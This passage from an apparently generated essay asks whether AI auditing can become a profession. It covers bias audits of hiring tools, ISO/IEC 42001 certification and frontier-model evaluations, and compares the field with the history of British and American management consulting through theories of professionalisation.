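# Can AI auditing become a profession? Lessons from consulting, futures studies and other unlicensed fields

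## What AI auditors and evaluators do, and what it means to lack a licence

AI auditing means checking an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria or claims. AI evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do, with or without a fixed standard. Both belong to AI assurance, which the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. The field is young, but *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites an estimate of more than 500 companies offering AI assurance goods and services in the UK, around 80 of them specialists. Anyone can enter the field and call themselves an AI auditor without a qualification.

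Practitioners disagree about how to use the word "audit". Of the 15 people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed, several with a background in fields like financial services held that it has a specific regulatory meaning and that nobody should use it casually. Others found it a useful shorthand for clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation running it, and verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a "qualified party" examines evidence to assure others that information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. The field has not settled what makes a party qualified.

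### A bias audit of a hiring tool

Eightfold AI, an American software company, sells a model that rates job applicants from zero to five stars for their fit with a role. New York City forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. BABL AI, an auditing firm in Iowa City, examined Eightfold's model for bias in 2026.

The central calculation is short. Take the share of a group's members who score at or above the median for all candidates; this is the group's scoring rate. Then divide it by the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group to get the impact ratio. In Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), 62.8% of women and 60.5% of men reached the median, so for men:

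impact ratio = 60.5 / 62.8 ≈ 0.96

Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Every group was above that threshold, including every combination of sex and race, and the lowest ratio was 0.88. The gender figures are based on 23.8 million assessments. Eightfold left out another 75 million records because it did not know the candidate's gender.

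Eightfold ran these tests itself, and BABL AI, the auditor, checked the company's methods and statements against a list of criteria. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) for another Eightfold product, which interviews applicants by voice, shows how limited the underlying data can be. Eightfold had too little data on real applicants for a meaningful test by race, so a language model simulated the candidates, using twelve personas such as "anxious" and "evasive". The candidate's name was the only indication of race. BABL AI drew special attention to this limitation and passed the product. BABL AI also chose its own criteria, which it built to fit the city's law in the "absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms.

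One of those criteria requires a written justification wherever a ratio falls below 0.80, so a low ratio does not by itself fail a tool or take it off the market. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the audit law does not require any specific action in response to the results, although anti-discrimination law still applies. The required numbers also leave out accuracy, as one practitioner complained to Groves and colleagues. For example, a tool that ranked a large pool of applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every group.

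The audit's readers are employers, who need it before they may use the tool, and in principle anyone who applies for a job. Employers must publish a summary with the date, the source of the data, the rates and the ratios. PwC (2026), for example, posted on its website the results of an audit completed in May.

### Certification of an AI management system

A company can also ask an outsider to examine mainly how it governs its AI, rather than the outputs of any one model. The standard usually used is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 that sets requirements for an organisation's AI policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and monitoring. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained a certificate under it from Schellman, a firm that audits companies against such standards (Anthropic, 2025).

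*What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, by Tamura (2025), a manager at Schellman, describes a two-stage process. In stage 1, which takes one or two days, the auditors read the company's policies and its methods for assessing risk and impact, and meet the people in charge, to see whether the system's design fits the standard. Stage 2 typically follows four to twelve weeks later and takes from three days to nine or more. The auditors then test whether the controls work in practice. For instance, they check whether the company carries out internal audits and corrects the faults it finds. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

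The evidence consists mostly of documents and conversations gathered over a week or two. It can support the claim that a company has a working system for managing AI risk, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular model is safe.

The certificate is mainly for customers and business partners. Anthropic makes it available on its Trust Center, the part of its website where clients look for security and compliance documents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings and likewise presented the result as an assurance to customers.

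### Testing a frontier model

METR is a nonprofit that measures what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can do on their own. In June 2026 it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

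METR then tested the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR cautioned that the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on choices in its analysis.

A time horizon is a measurement with no pass mark, so the developer, a government or a worried reader must decide what follows from it. The developer also sees the measurement first. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before it was published, as METR disclosed at the top of the post.

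Those terms were fairly ordinary. Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, found that developers took part voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts drawn up case by case, and that most evaluators could only send the model queries and read its answers. By their definitions, nearly all of this work was evaluation, and full frontier AI auditing did not yet exist, though they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later allowed more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier engagements.

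### The ladder from open entry to a licence

The table lists the usual arrangements for entry to an occupation, from the loosest control to the tightest. Most of the examples come from Groves and colleagues.

| Step | What it means | A familiar case |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Anyone may do the work and use the title | Management consultants |
| Registration | A body keeps a public list of practitioners and sets conditions for joining it | Toxicologists in the UK, who must renew their place on a register every five years |
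| Certification | An organisation attests that a person is competent; people without the certificate may still work | Privacy officers, who often take a certificate but do not need one |
| Protected title | The law reserves a title for qualified people, though others may do much of the same work | Chartered surveyors and chartered accountants |
| Accreditation | A recognised body attests that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify | Medical laboratories |
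| Licence | The law forbids the work to anyone without permission | Doctors |

The ladder is a simplification, because accreditation applies to organisations while the other steps mostly apply to people. An accredited laboratory can still employ staff who each need a licence. People also use "certification" both for a person's competence and for a product or company that meets a standard. The Swiss government's *Accreditation and certification* defines accreditation as recognition that the body doing the checking is competent, and certification as confirmation that whatever it checked meets the requirements.

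Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, can involve three kinds of organisation. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the standard but issues no certificates. Certifiers such as Schellman issue them, and ANAB, an American accreditation body, judges whether certifiers are fit to do so. ANAB's requirements, listed in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)*, include a further standard written for certifiers. ISO lets each certifier decide whether to seek accreditation, but firms do seek it and advertise it. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced that it was the first in the world to hold American, British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

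Bias auditors in New York City need no licence. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors, and its guidance requires them to be independent but not to have any skill in statistics, employment law or anything else. An auditor must exercise objective and impartial judgement, must not work for the employer or the vendor, must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool being audited, and must hold no direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. Evaluators of frontier models are also unlicensed, which is why Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiered certifications.

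Individuals can earn certificates, but none has become the one that clients expect. BABL AI and ForHumanity both train and certify auditors. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors runs training and has a code of conduct. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of risk management, preferably spread across a team. They did not agree on how to turn this into a defined set of practices, and many proposed their own organisation as the one that should certify practitioners.

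An occupation in this position is weakly credentialed, meaning that anyone can enter it, its titles are unprotected, and no single qualification is expected. The term describes entry requirements, not practitioners' skill. Some AI evaluators are among the most capable technical researchers in their field, but an outsider can't tell them by title from someone who took up the work last month.

### First, second and third parties

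A client who cannot easily judge an auditor's skill can at least ask what ties the auditor has to the company being audited. Audits are usually classified on this basis as first-, second- or third-party. The glossary by Groves and colleagues defines first-party work as a company's assessment of its own products or practices, second-party work as assessment by an outside provider that has a contract with the company, and third-party work as assessment by reviewers who have no such contract, such as a government-appointed inspector. They add that the boundary between second and third party can blur in practice.

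By that strict test, all the examples above are second-party work. BABL AI audited Eightfold for a fee, Schellman certified a client, and METR signed a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. Much of the industry would call them all third-party. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the international definition of certification as a "third-party attestation", although companies ordinarily hire their own certifiers. Brundage and colleagues apply the term to auditors who work under contract with developers, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes evaluations done in partnership with developers as a way to pilot "third-party evaluator arrangements". The UK government uses "third-party providers" for firms that sell assurance tools.

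In this looser and more common sense, "third-party" means only that the work comes from a body outside the organisation examined. It doesn't specify who pays that body, who decides what it may see or who approves its report. But the strict sense has a practical drawback, because unless a government steps in, the reviewer with the fewest ties to a company will often have the least access to it. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products, and developers who give more access typically do so by contract.

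### Trust without a licence

A licence spares the public some of this effort. Patients do not have to test a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy, because the law bars people who failed the examinations from practising. Buyers of AI assurance have no such filter, and Groves and colleagues observe that they also have little evidence for comparing providers' quality. Management consultants and futurists have worked under similar conditions for decades, and sociologists have theories about why some occupations overcome them and others never do. Without a licence, practitioners can offer certificates, build a reputation, join a large firm with a known name, write common standards, or persuade a government to recognise or require their work. Any of these may win clients without improving the work, and several give influence to whoever sets the examination, owns the brand or pays the bill. The question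 for AI auditing is therefore which ways of earning trust are open to a field without a licence, and what drawbacks each has.

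## How occupations gain control of their work

In the sociology of work, a profession is an occupation that has substantial control over who may do its work and what counts as doing it well. Doctors have this control, but management consultants mostly do not. Most sociologists who have tried to explain how occupations gain it agree that skill alone is not enough, but they disagree about what else is needed. Which developments in AI auditing matter therefore depends on whose explanation is right.

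### Wilensky's sequence of steps

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, disputed the belief, common in the early 1960s, that work in general was becoming professional. He compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence by which the established professions had developed. People begin doing the work full time. They set up a training school, which soon forms links with a university, and then start a local and later a national association. They then win legal protection and finally adopt a formal code of ethics. The order is fairly loose, and Maestripieri (2016), in *Professionalization at work*, puts the association before the schools in her summary of it. Newer occupations often departed from the sequence, which Wilensky attributed to power struggles and the pursuit of status.

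The theory behind the steps is that an occupation can defend an exclusive claim to its work if its knowledge is neither so vague that laypeople think they already have it, nor so narrow that someone can turn it into a routine. Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, called this the most original theme of his article and was surprised that readers paid more attention to other parts. He thought the best knowledge base combines what people learn from books with what they absorb through supervised practice, because the combination takes years to acquire and makes the public believe the craft is hard.

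Some of the knowledge used in AI auditing is too general to support a strong claim to expertise, and some is too specific. Any lawyer, manager or ethicist can claim to understand principles such as fairness and transparency, while a few lines of code can compute the impact ratio in a New York bias audit. Auditors have a stronger claim to expertise in judgements that fall between these extremes, such as whether simulated job applicants can stand in for real ones. By Wilensky's theory, auditors are therefore more likely to gain control of their work if they specialise in such judgements and teach them through supervised work, and have little chance if they only certify people for knowing some principles and a checklist.

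Wilensky also had data on the loyalties of 490 professors, lawyers and engineers. Working in a bureaucracy seemed to weaken their ideal of service more than it threatened their autonomy, and an orientation towards clients undermined colleagues' control over one another. The second finding is a bad sign for AI auditors, whose clients can usually hire someone else. If an auditor's next job depends mainly on a client's approval, colleagues have little power to enforce shared norms.

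### Larson's professional project

Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) covers some of the same history but treats it as a campaign for income and status. She called the campaign a "professional project" to emphasise that particular reformers and practitioners led it. They used scarce specialised knowledge to gain another scarce resource, a secure and well-rewarded place in the market.

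Larson explains in *Professions Today*, a 2018 essay about her own book, that a professional service is inseparable from the person who provides it, so an occupation must first give its practitioners similar training. Common training makes the service recognisable and allows practitioners to present it as better than the alternatives. But recruits will accept a long training only if it leads to protection from untrained competitors. Larson argues that the market can't supply this protection by itself, so practitioners must eventually ask the state for it and justify the request by principles from outside the market.

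The point about recruits goes back at least to Adam Smith, who justified professionals' high earnings by the tedium and expense of their education and the poor odds of success (Dingwall, 2004, *Professions and social order in a global society*).

Larson insists that superior knowledge was never enough to defeat rivals. She cites Matthew Ramsey's comparative work on medicine, which found that a strong state could give doctors privileges before they had demonstrated any technical superiority. State protection can also be partial. England's medical reform of 1858 created a register of qualified practitioners, but unregistered healers could go on working as long as they did not pretend to be registered.

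In Larson's terms, training in AI auditing currently gives a person some knowledge and a line on a CV. Someone who can test frontier models can find work without a certificate, and having one brings no work that is closed to others. Several organisations offer their own training or credentials, so buyers have no single product to recognise. Larson's theory predicts that voluntary certificates will multiply without closing the market to people without them, and that this will change only if a government gives one of the certificates legal weight.

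### Abbott's contest over jurisdictions

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) analyses professions through their work and their competition with other occupations for it. An occupation's jurisdiction is its recognised claim to a particular kind of work. Two occupations can seldom have full control of the same task, so when one gains control, another usually loses it. New technologies, laws and organisations keep creating tasks that no occupation yet controls. Occupations press their claims to these tasks before the public, in law and in the workplace. The contest may end with one group in full control, with the work divided, or with one group supervising another.

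Occupations compete for work mainly through abstract knowledge, which lets them redescribe a problem as one of their own. Abbott gives the example of Americans' everyday unhappiness around 1900, which had been largely the business of the clergy. Neurologists explained it as a disorder of the nerves, and psychiatrists later explained it as a failure of adjustment. The clergy had no comparable theory to defend their claim, and by the 1920s some ministers were studying psychiatric ideas to use in their pastoral work.

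Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis (classifying a problem), inference (reasoning about it) and treatment (acting on it). METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is roughly a diagnosis. Working out what the figure implies about danger requires inference. The developer decides on any treatment, such as delaying a release or adding safeguards. An occupation that only supplies measurements for others to act on has at most an advisory jurisdiction.

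By Abbott's reasoning, AI auditors would have a better chance of controlling their work if they developed a general theory of AI failures that covered what to test, how to interpret the results and how to respond. If they don't, accountants, lawyers and security testers can each take over the part of the work that resembles their own.

### Does an association count as progress?

In Wilensky's sequence, forming an association or adopting a code of ethics is a step toward becoming a profession. In Larson's and Abbott's theories, the importance of either step depends on whether it keeps anyone out of the occupation or secures any work for its members.

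| Development in AI auditing | A step in Wilensky's sequence? | Does it exclude anyone or secure a task? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist firms and nonprofits do the work full time | Yes | No, anyone else may offer the same service |
| BABL AI, ForHumanity and others train or certify people | Yes, though a university school would count for more | No, people without a certificate may still work |
| Practitioners have formed the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | Yes | No, non-members may still work |
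| That association has a code of conduct | Yes, but it came before any legal protection | No, a member who left could carry on auditing |
| New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools | In part, since the law regulates the audit and not the auditor's training | It secures a task and excludes employers and vendors, but reserves the task for no occupation |

The middle column shows that AI auditing has come a long way in a few years, but the right-hand column shows that it has barely started. The right-hand column is the better guide to control, because practitioners can found an association and adopt a code without permission, but they need buyers or the law to help them exclude a competitor. New York's law is the most interesting row because the city created demand for a new kind of work and then left it open to any independent person.

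Wilensky would probably accept much of this. He argued that very few occupations would ever achieve the authority of medicine or law, and he treated exclusive jurisdiction as part of that authority. Many readers nonetheless took his sequence as instructions. He was astonished by how many leaders of professional associations asked him to help them achieve professional status, and he turned them down.

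An association can still help practitioners prepare to gain control of their work. Larson now says she was wrong to treat professions as unified from the start, because practitioners had to build that unity before they could make a common claim. If a government later wants an examination for AI auditors, an association that already has a respected one will have an advantage. But the existence of an association is weak evidence that practitioners will gain control. The effect of expelling a member is better evidence. If the expelled member's clients neither know nor care, the association controls very little.

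### Freidson's third logic

In *Professionalism, the Third Logic*, Freidson (2001) compared three ways of organising work. Consumers control work in a free market, managers control it in a bureaucracy, and practitioners control it under professionalism. Practitioners do this by deciding who may enter the occupation, keeping others from doing similar work and setting the criteria for judging their own work. Freidson meant the three as ideal types, simplified models that real occupations match only in part.

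Control of one's own work is a considerable privilege, and Freidson argued that it depends on people believing that the work requires special training and cannot be standardised. In his account, control depends on this belief, whatever the tasks are actually like. He used the term discretionary specialisation for work that calls for fresh judgement in each case, however narrow its subject. He contrasted it with the mechanical specialisation of Adam Smith's pin factory, where each worker repeated one small task, such as straightening wire.

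AI auditors therefore face a trade-off between common standards and control over their work. Buyers and governments want standards so that two auditors who examine the same system reach the same answer. But the more completely a standard specifies the procedure, the weaker the case for letting auditors govern themselves, and the easier it is to give the work to cheaper staff or software. Evaluators of frontier models have a stronger case for using their own judgment. METR's time-horizon estimate, for example, changes with choices made in the analysis, which is a good argument for experienced evaluators but may also make clients doubt the estimate.

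In Freidson's ideal type, practitioners also make the final decisions about their work. But OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. Freidson would expect AI auditing to fail as a profession while such terms are normal, however skilled the evaluators are.

### The public interest and the monopoly

Freidson, who defended professional monopolies, worried most that professionals would lose the ethical independence to resist others who want to use their knowledge purely for profit. If an auditor in an open market refuses to approve a misleading report, the client can go to someone more obliging. But if every auditor must belong to a body that expels people for approving such reports, the client has nowhere else to go, and the auditor has much less to lose by refusing. This seems to me the best argument for closing the field, and it applies with some force to AI auditing,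 where a few large developers could make up much of an evaluator's business.

NASBA (2026), which represents the boards that license American accountants, argues more broadly that education, licensure and regulation protect the public from incompetence. It cites the Boeing 737 Max disasters and the collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida. NASBA has an interest in licensing, and its examples are not strong evidence. Florida already required licensed engineers to design such buildings, so licensing did not prevent the collapse, though one disaster doesn't show how many others it did prevent.

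Critics reply that the rules that keep out incompetent practitioners also keep out competent rivals and let insiders charge more. Wilensky reports that the sociologist C. Wright Mills and other critics saw "the venality and fakery of a used car dealer" in the established professions, and regarded much professional knowledge as mystification that served to maintain a monopoly. Wilensky thought this view was as one-sided as the idealised view of professionals as selfless experts. Maestripieri's account of Italy partly supports the critics. The Italian state created professional orders and registers to guarantee clients a minimum standard, but she argues that they have become mainly a way for professional groups to protect their privileges.

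The public-interest case for restricting entry to a field gets stronger as the field gets better at recognising good work, and AI auditing is still far from doing this well. The practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed did not agree on a defined set of practices, so a competence exam written today would partly reflect the habits of whoever wrote it. It might admit people who are good at paperwork and exclude independent researchers who find faults that companies would rather not discuss.

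### Occupational and corporate professionalism

Most of these theories describe independent practitioners who run their own practices and organise through an association, but many professionals today work for very large firms. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in the introduction to a journal issue on professions and organisations, argue that employers have become places where occupations compete for control, and that employers now also make professional rules themselves. Accountants, engineers and personnel managers, for example, have long competed for the key posts inside companies. The largest British law firms set up their own training for associates, which differed in content and assessment from the broad programme that the Law Society favoured.

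*Professions in Turbulent Times* (Evetts) describes professionalism as a value that implies occupational control of the work, and considers how employment in organisations challenges it. Her earlier article, *The construction of professionalism in new and existing occupational contexts* (2003), treats professionalism as a discourse, a way of talking that people use to bring about change in an occupation. Managers can use it too. When they tell staff to "be professional", they may mean meeting targets and following procedure, which is close to the opposite of what Freidson meant by professionalism.

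AI auditing could therefore follow either of two forms of professionalism. Under occupational professionalism, practitioners control the work through individual membership, examinations and discipline. Under corporate professionalism, large employers shape the association by joining as members, and the credentials draw on the firms' own schemes for assessing competence. Muzio and other colleagues developed the idea of corporate professionalism partly from the case of the British consultants' associations.

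Whether a professional body's members are individuals or firms matters most when something goes wrong. A body of individuals can expel a bad auditor, who then loses standing with every employer, while a body of firms has to discipline the organisations that fund it. If only firms are members, a junior evaluator who objects to a report could complain to a manager but might have no colleagues outside the firm with the authority to help.

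One can tell which form is emerging by checking whether individuals or firms hold the memberships and credentials that clients ask for. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 goes to certifying firms such as BSI, not to the people who carry out the audits. This suggests that established firms may gain recognition well before individual AI auditors do. Some practitioners will manage without either form. Maestripieri interviewed a freelance Italian consultant who based her claim to professional status on personal networks, learning on the job and success in the market.

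### Eyal's networks of expertise

Gil Eyal, a sociologist at Columbia University, separates the question of who controls expert work from how that work gets done. In *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013), he treats expertise as a network of people, tools, concepts and institutions, not simply as something experts possess. His main case is the rise in autism diagnoses in the United States, which he traces to the closing of large institutions for children with intellectual disabilities. Parents, psychologists and therapists then built a new way of identifying and treating autism, with checklists parents could fill in and behavioural therapies they could help carry out at home. The network gained influence by sharing its methods widely, whereas a profession would have tried to reserve them for its members.

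METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description well. It required skilled researchers, but also a suite of tasks, measurements of how long people take to do them, and OpenAI's cooperation. Without the access OpenAI gave, the same researchers would have learned considerably less.

Eyal's approach predicts success when more participants join such a network and have reasons to stay: developers who grant access, governments that can require it, researchers who share tests, and users who report harms. It predicts trouble when one participant can withdraw something nobody else can replace, as a developer can withdraw access. AI auditing could therefore become useful without becoming a profession. A law could also create a licensed profession that isn't useful, because its auditors lack the access they need to find anything out.

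### The limits of reasoning from a few cases

Eighteen occupations are a small sample, and they differ in far more ways than any theory can separate. Larson acknowledges that she studied only England and the United States, relied on other people's histories, and saw a consistency in the professional project that was visible only in hindsight. In Germany the state set strict examinations that the professions did not control. Muzio and Kirkpatrick describe a similar contrast between an Anglo-American route, led by self-employed practitioners, and a Continental route through the state and its offices. A theory drawn from Victorian doctors may not apply well in a country where the government decides from the start who may audit AI.

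Choosing cases by their outcome is a more serious problem. Management consulting and futures studies are natural comparisons for AI auditing because they too lack a licence, but studying only unlicensed fields can't show why some occupations obtain one. English physicians, surgeons and apothecaries had separate and competing bodies, and Parliament still gave them a common register in 1858. So even if consulting and futures studies both had rival associations, that wouldn't show that rivalry prevents an occupation from becoming a profession. A fair comparison has to include occupations that began open and later restricted entry, such as medicine and accountancy. Studying only the successes leads to the opposite mistake of assuming that whatever doctors and lawyers happened to do is what made their occupations professions.

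The older professions took decades to gain control of their work, which makes the comparison with AI auditing even harder. The lack of a licence for AI auditors in 2026 could be a failure or simply an early stage.

The theories also explain outcomes that were already known, whereas the outcome for AI auditing is still open, which makes it a reasonable test. If companies came to insist on one auditor's certificate without government backing, Larson's claim that the market can't create this kind of recognition would be wrong, at least for this field. If a government reserved the work for auditors who had no distinctive theory, and they kept it despite competition from better-equipped rivals, Abbott would have put too much weight on abstract knowledge.

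## Management consulting: how large firms reshaped the professional associations

British management consultants took most of the steps in Wilensky's sequence by founding associations, adopting codes of conduct, setting an entrance examination and seeking a Royal Charter. They still did not gain control of their work, and anyone in Britain can call themselves a management consultant. Kirkpatrick, Muzio and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational dominance and the rise of corporate professionalism*, attribute this largely to the big consulting firms. When those firms lost interest in a profession of individual practitioners, the associations changed their rules to win the firms back.

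Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed two associations from 1956 to 2007. The Management Consultancies Association (MCA) had firms as members, while the Institute of Management Consultants (IMC) began with individual members. They copied about 4,000 pages from the archives, some 3,000 of them on the MCA, and searched national newspapers and the trade press. They also interviewed ten people who had been prominent in the associations and had worked for leading firms, usually in senior roles. They used process tracing, which meant putting the events in order and then working back from surprising decisions to their likely causes. They had no access to the firms' internal papers, so their account of the firms' motives relies on the associations' files, the press and interviewees' memories.

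Their article also gives conflicting dates for some of the steps. *The Failure of Consulting Professionalism?* (Butler and Collins, 2016) draws on the IMC's own minutes, journals and annual reports, so its dates are the better guide to what the IMC did.

### Strict entry rules

The British government took an interest in consultants before they had an association. In 1948, acting on a recommendation from the Board of Trade, the British Institute of Management produced a report calling for a register of approved consultants, to help clients find suitable advisers and keep disreputable ones out of the market. In 1956 the four largest consulting firms, all with roots in engineering, founded the MCA, partly to head off tighter regulation. They earned about three-quarters of the industry's estimated £4 million in fees. The government lost interest once the firms had promised to regulate themselves.

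To join the MCA, a firm had to have worked in Britain for at least five years and employ at least five consultants, 80% of them with a degree or equivalent qualification. Members could not advertise directly or promote another company's goods or services. In 1967 the MCA rejected Arthur Andersen, an American accounting firm that later became one of the largest in consulting, because too few of its staff had more than five years' experience. The membership committee also recorded its "disquiet" at the firm's aggressive approach to the work.

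The IMC, founded in 1962, was closer to a traditional professional body. It admitted individual consultants and aimed to control who entered the occupation and how they practised inside firms. It had a coat of arms by 1965 and a disciplinary committee by 1972. The large firms supported it at first. One person interviewed by Kirkpatrick and colleagues said that the four firms behind the MCA paid their employees' IMC fees. In 1969 the IMC's journal reported that its members made up almost 60% of the consultants working in Britain.

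### The examination and the Royal Charter

The IMC's main ambition was a Royal Charter. The Privy Council, which advises the monarch, grants charters to bodies that are pre-eminent in their field and represent a distinct body of knowledge. The IMC told its members in 1972 that a charter would legally protect the term "management consultant" and so let the IMC control who entered the field. To apply convincingly, it first had to show that consultants shared some knowledge it could test.

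It planned a written examination for 1973, shelved the idea, and ran trials in 1978 and 1979. From May 1980 every new member had to pass the examination. Previously a consultant could join after working for six months under an existing member's guidance. Candidates now had to show competence in a specialism of their choice, such as marketing or human resources, and in the general practice of advising managers.

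The IMC expected the examination to attract members by making membership worth having. Instead, many eligible consultants did not take it, and Butler and Collins report that membership fell from 3,021 at the end of 1980 to 2,731 at the end of 1982. Larson's theory explains this well, because the IMC could not protect recruits from untrained competitors, and consultants who ignored the examination could do all the same work for the same clients.

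The large firms also disliked the examination, because they had trained their own staff for years and did not want an outside body to interfere. By 1983 they no longer encouraged employees to join the IMC, and their managing directors were no longer willing to sit on its council. The examination and the loss of the firms' support came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decline.

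In 1983 the IMC considered three options: keeping the examination, which risked a collapse in membership; relaxing the entry rules, which would weaken the case for a charter; and merging with another institute, which might also weaken that case. At a one-day meeting that October, the council chose to relax the rules and replaced the written paper with an oral interview, suspending the compulsory examination after about three and a half years. Kirkpatrick and colleagues date the suspension to 1982, but the record of the meeting confirms the later date.

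The IMC gave up its best evidence of a testable body of knowledge, but the concession failed in its main purpose of winning back the large firms. More sole practitioners and small firms joined, but in 1985 the ten largest practices still had an estimated 1,600 staff who were not members. In 1992 the IMC's officials learned at an exploratory meeting with the Clerk of the Privy Council that the institute could not get a charter in the short term.

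### From independent to objective advice

The MCA had begun to relax its rules much earlier. In the late 1960s it waived the experience requirement for accounting firms such as Price Waterhouse, which mostly hired graduates. In 1971 it admitted A.T. Kearney, an American strategy firm whose staff had MBAs but too little experience to meet the requirement. PA, then the largest consulting firm in Britain, left the MCA for a time in 1975 because of its ban on advertising, and PA's chairman complained that the association risked stifling competition. The MCA lifted the ban in the 1990s.

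The MCA's most revealing change was to rewrite its code to require "objective" advice instead of independent advice. By the 1990s many large consulting firms also sold or installed software and had alliances with the companies that made it. One interviewee explained that a firm with a strategic alliance with Oracle could not claim to be independent when it advised a client on software. Kirkpatrick and colleagues date the change to 1997 in one place and 1998 in another. The earlier date fits better, because the MCA made the change to admit such firms and IBM joined in 1997.

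Independence is easier for an outsider to check than objectivity. It depends mostly on contracts, ownership and payments, which a client can ask to see. Objectivity describes how a person reasons, and even a consultant with a large stake in the answer can sincerely claim it, so the new code was much harder to break, though it still sounded like a professional commitment.

The firms could press for such changes because they needed the associations less and less. McKinsey, an American strategy firm, opened in London in 1959 and refused to join the MCA. The head of its London office in the 1970s credited its reputation largely to its work for Shell and ICI, two of the country's biggest companies. A former president of the IMC recalled that senior people in the large firms came to see having worked for Price Waterhouse or KPMG as enough of a qualification.

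The IMC then handed part of its job to the firms. In 1993 it introduced the Certified Management Consultant qualification, which judged people by their competence at work. Its later Certified Practice scheme let a firm compare its in-house standards with the IMC's and then vouch for its own staff. IBM's managers liked the scheme, and by 2008 the IMC's successor had 147 "recognised" and 17 "premier" practices, KPMG and PA among them. The IMC's chief executive had warned in 2002 that a firm might get its certification and then do nothing to encourage employees to join.

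By that year the IMC's members made up 7% of an estimated 57,000 British consultants, down from almost 60%. Membership had actually risen by roughly a thousand since 1980, to about 4,000. The share fell because the industry had grown enormously and most of the newcomers saw no reason to join.

The IMC's finances were also weakening, and it looked for a partner. It considered merging with the MCA, but in 2005 it dissolved and became part of the Chartered Management Institute (CMI). The CMI was formerly the British Institute of Management, which had called for a register of consultants in 1948.

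### Why the associations gave way

Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the result corporate professionalism. In their model, the large firms change their priorities, and the associations respond by admitting more kinds of members and applying their rules less strictly. Four conditions made the associations likely to respond this way.

- **The large firms were older than the associations.** They already had their own methods and training, and they created and funded the MCA. In law, by contrast, large firms did not lead the early development of the field.
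- **The state was indifferent.** A charter or licence would have given the associations some authority that did not depend on the firms' goodwill. From the 1980s, governments preferred to remove professional monopolies and to protect themselves as customers through better purchasing.
- **The set of large firms kept changing.** Engineering firms gave way to accounting, strategy and technology firms, and the old rules tended to exclude each new group. An association that held to those rules would soon have represented only the firms in decline.
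- **Two associations competed.** Both wanted to speak for consulting, so when one relaxed its standards the other had a reason to follow.

The conditions also reinforced each other. Because no law restricted entry, new kinds of firm could grow large without the associations' approval, and once they were large, the associations had to include them.

The evidence for rivalry between the MCA and the IMC is the weakest. A trade magazine did complain in 1998 about an "unedifying turf war", but the timing doesn't show the two bodies matching each other's changes. The MCA was already waiving its experience rule in the late 1960s, more than ten years before the IMC introduced its examination. The two bodies also recruited mostly different members for much of the period, and a firm could later join both, as IBM did. A single association might have made much the same concessions.

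A study of one occupation can't show which of the four conditions were necessary. Other scholars have put more weight on consultants' knowledge, which is fragmented and borrowed from several fields. Butler and Collins accept this as part of the explanation, and their archival material includes some good evidence for it. In 1983 the IMC noted that people who advised companies on computers tended to think of themselves as computer specialists and looked to the British Computer Society for recognition. By 2002 it conceded that many of its members got their technical standards from another institute, such as the accountants' or the marketers'. That left the IMC with ethics and general skills, and it admitted that the skills were harder to define and measure.

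This is close to what Abbott would predict for an occupation without a distinctive body of abstract knowledge. The lack of such knowledge also helps explain the firms' power. If all consultants had needed the same difficult knowledge, a famous employer's training could less easily have replaced an examination in it.

### The United States and "image professionalism"

American consulting firms also used professional associations when they were new and relied on them less once they were well known. The United States had almost no management consulting industry before the First World War but a well-established one by 1945. David, Sine and Haveman (2004), in *Exploiting Institutional Change*, find this growth puzzling. No law required companies to hire consultants, no one had clearly shown that consultants were worth the money, and companies could have given the work to their own managers. Administrative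 staff were already growing, from about 8 per 100 production workers in 1900 to about 18 in 1928.

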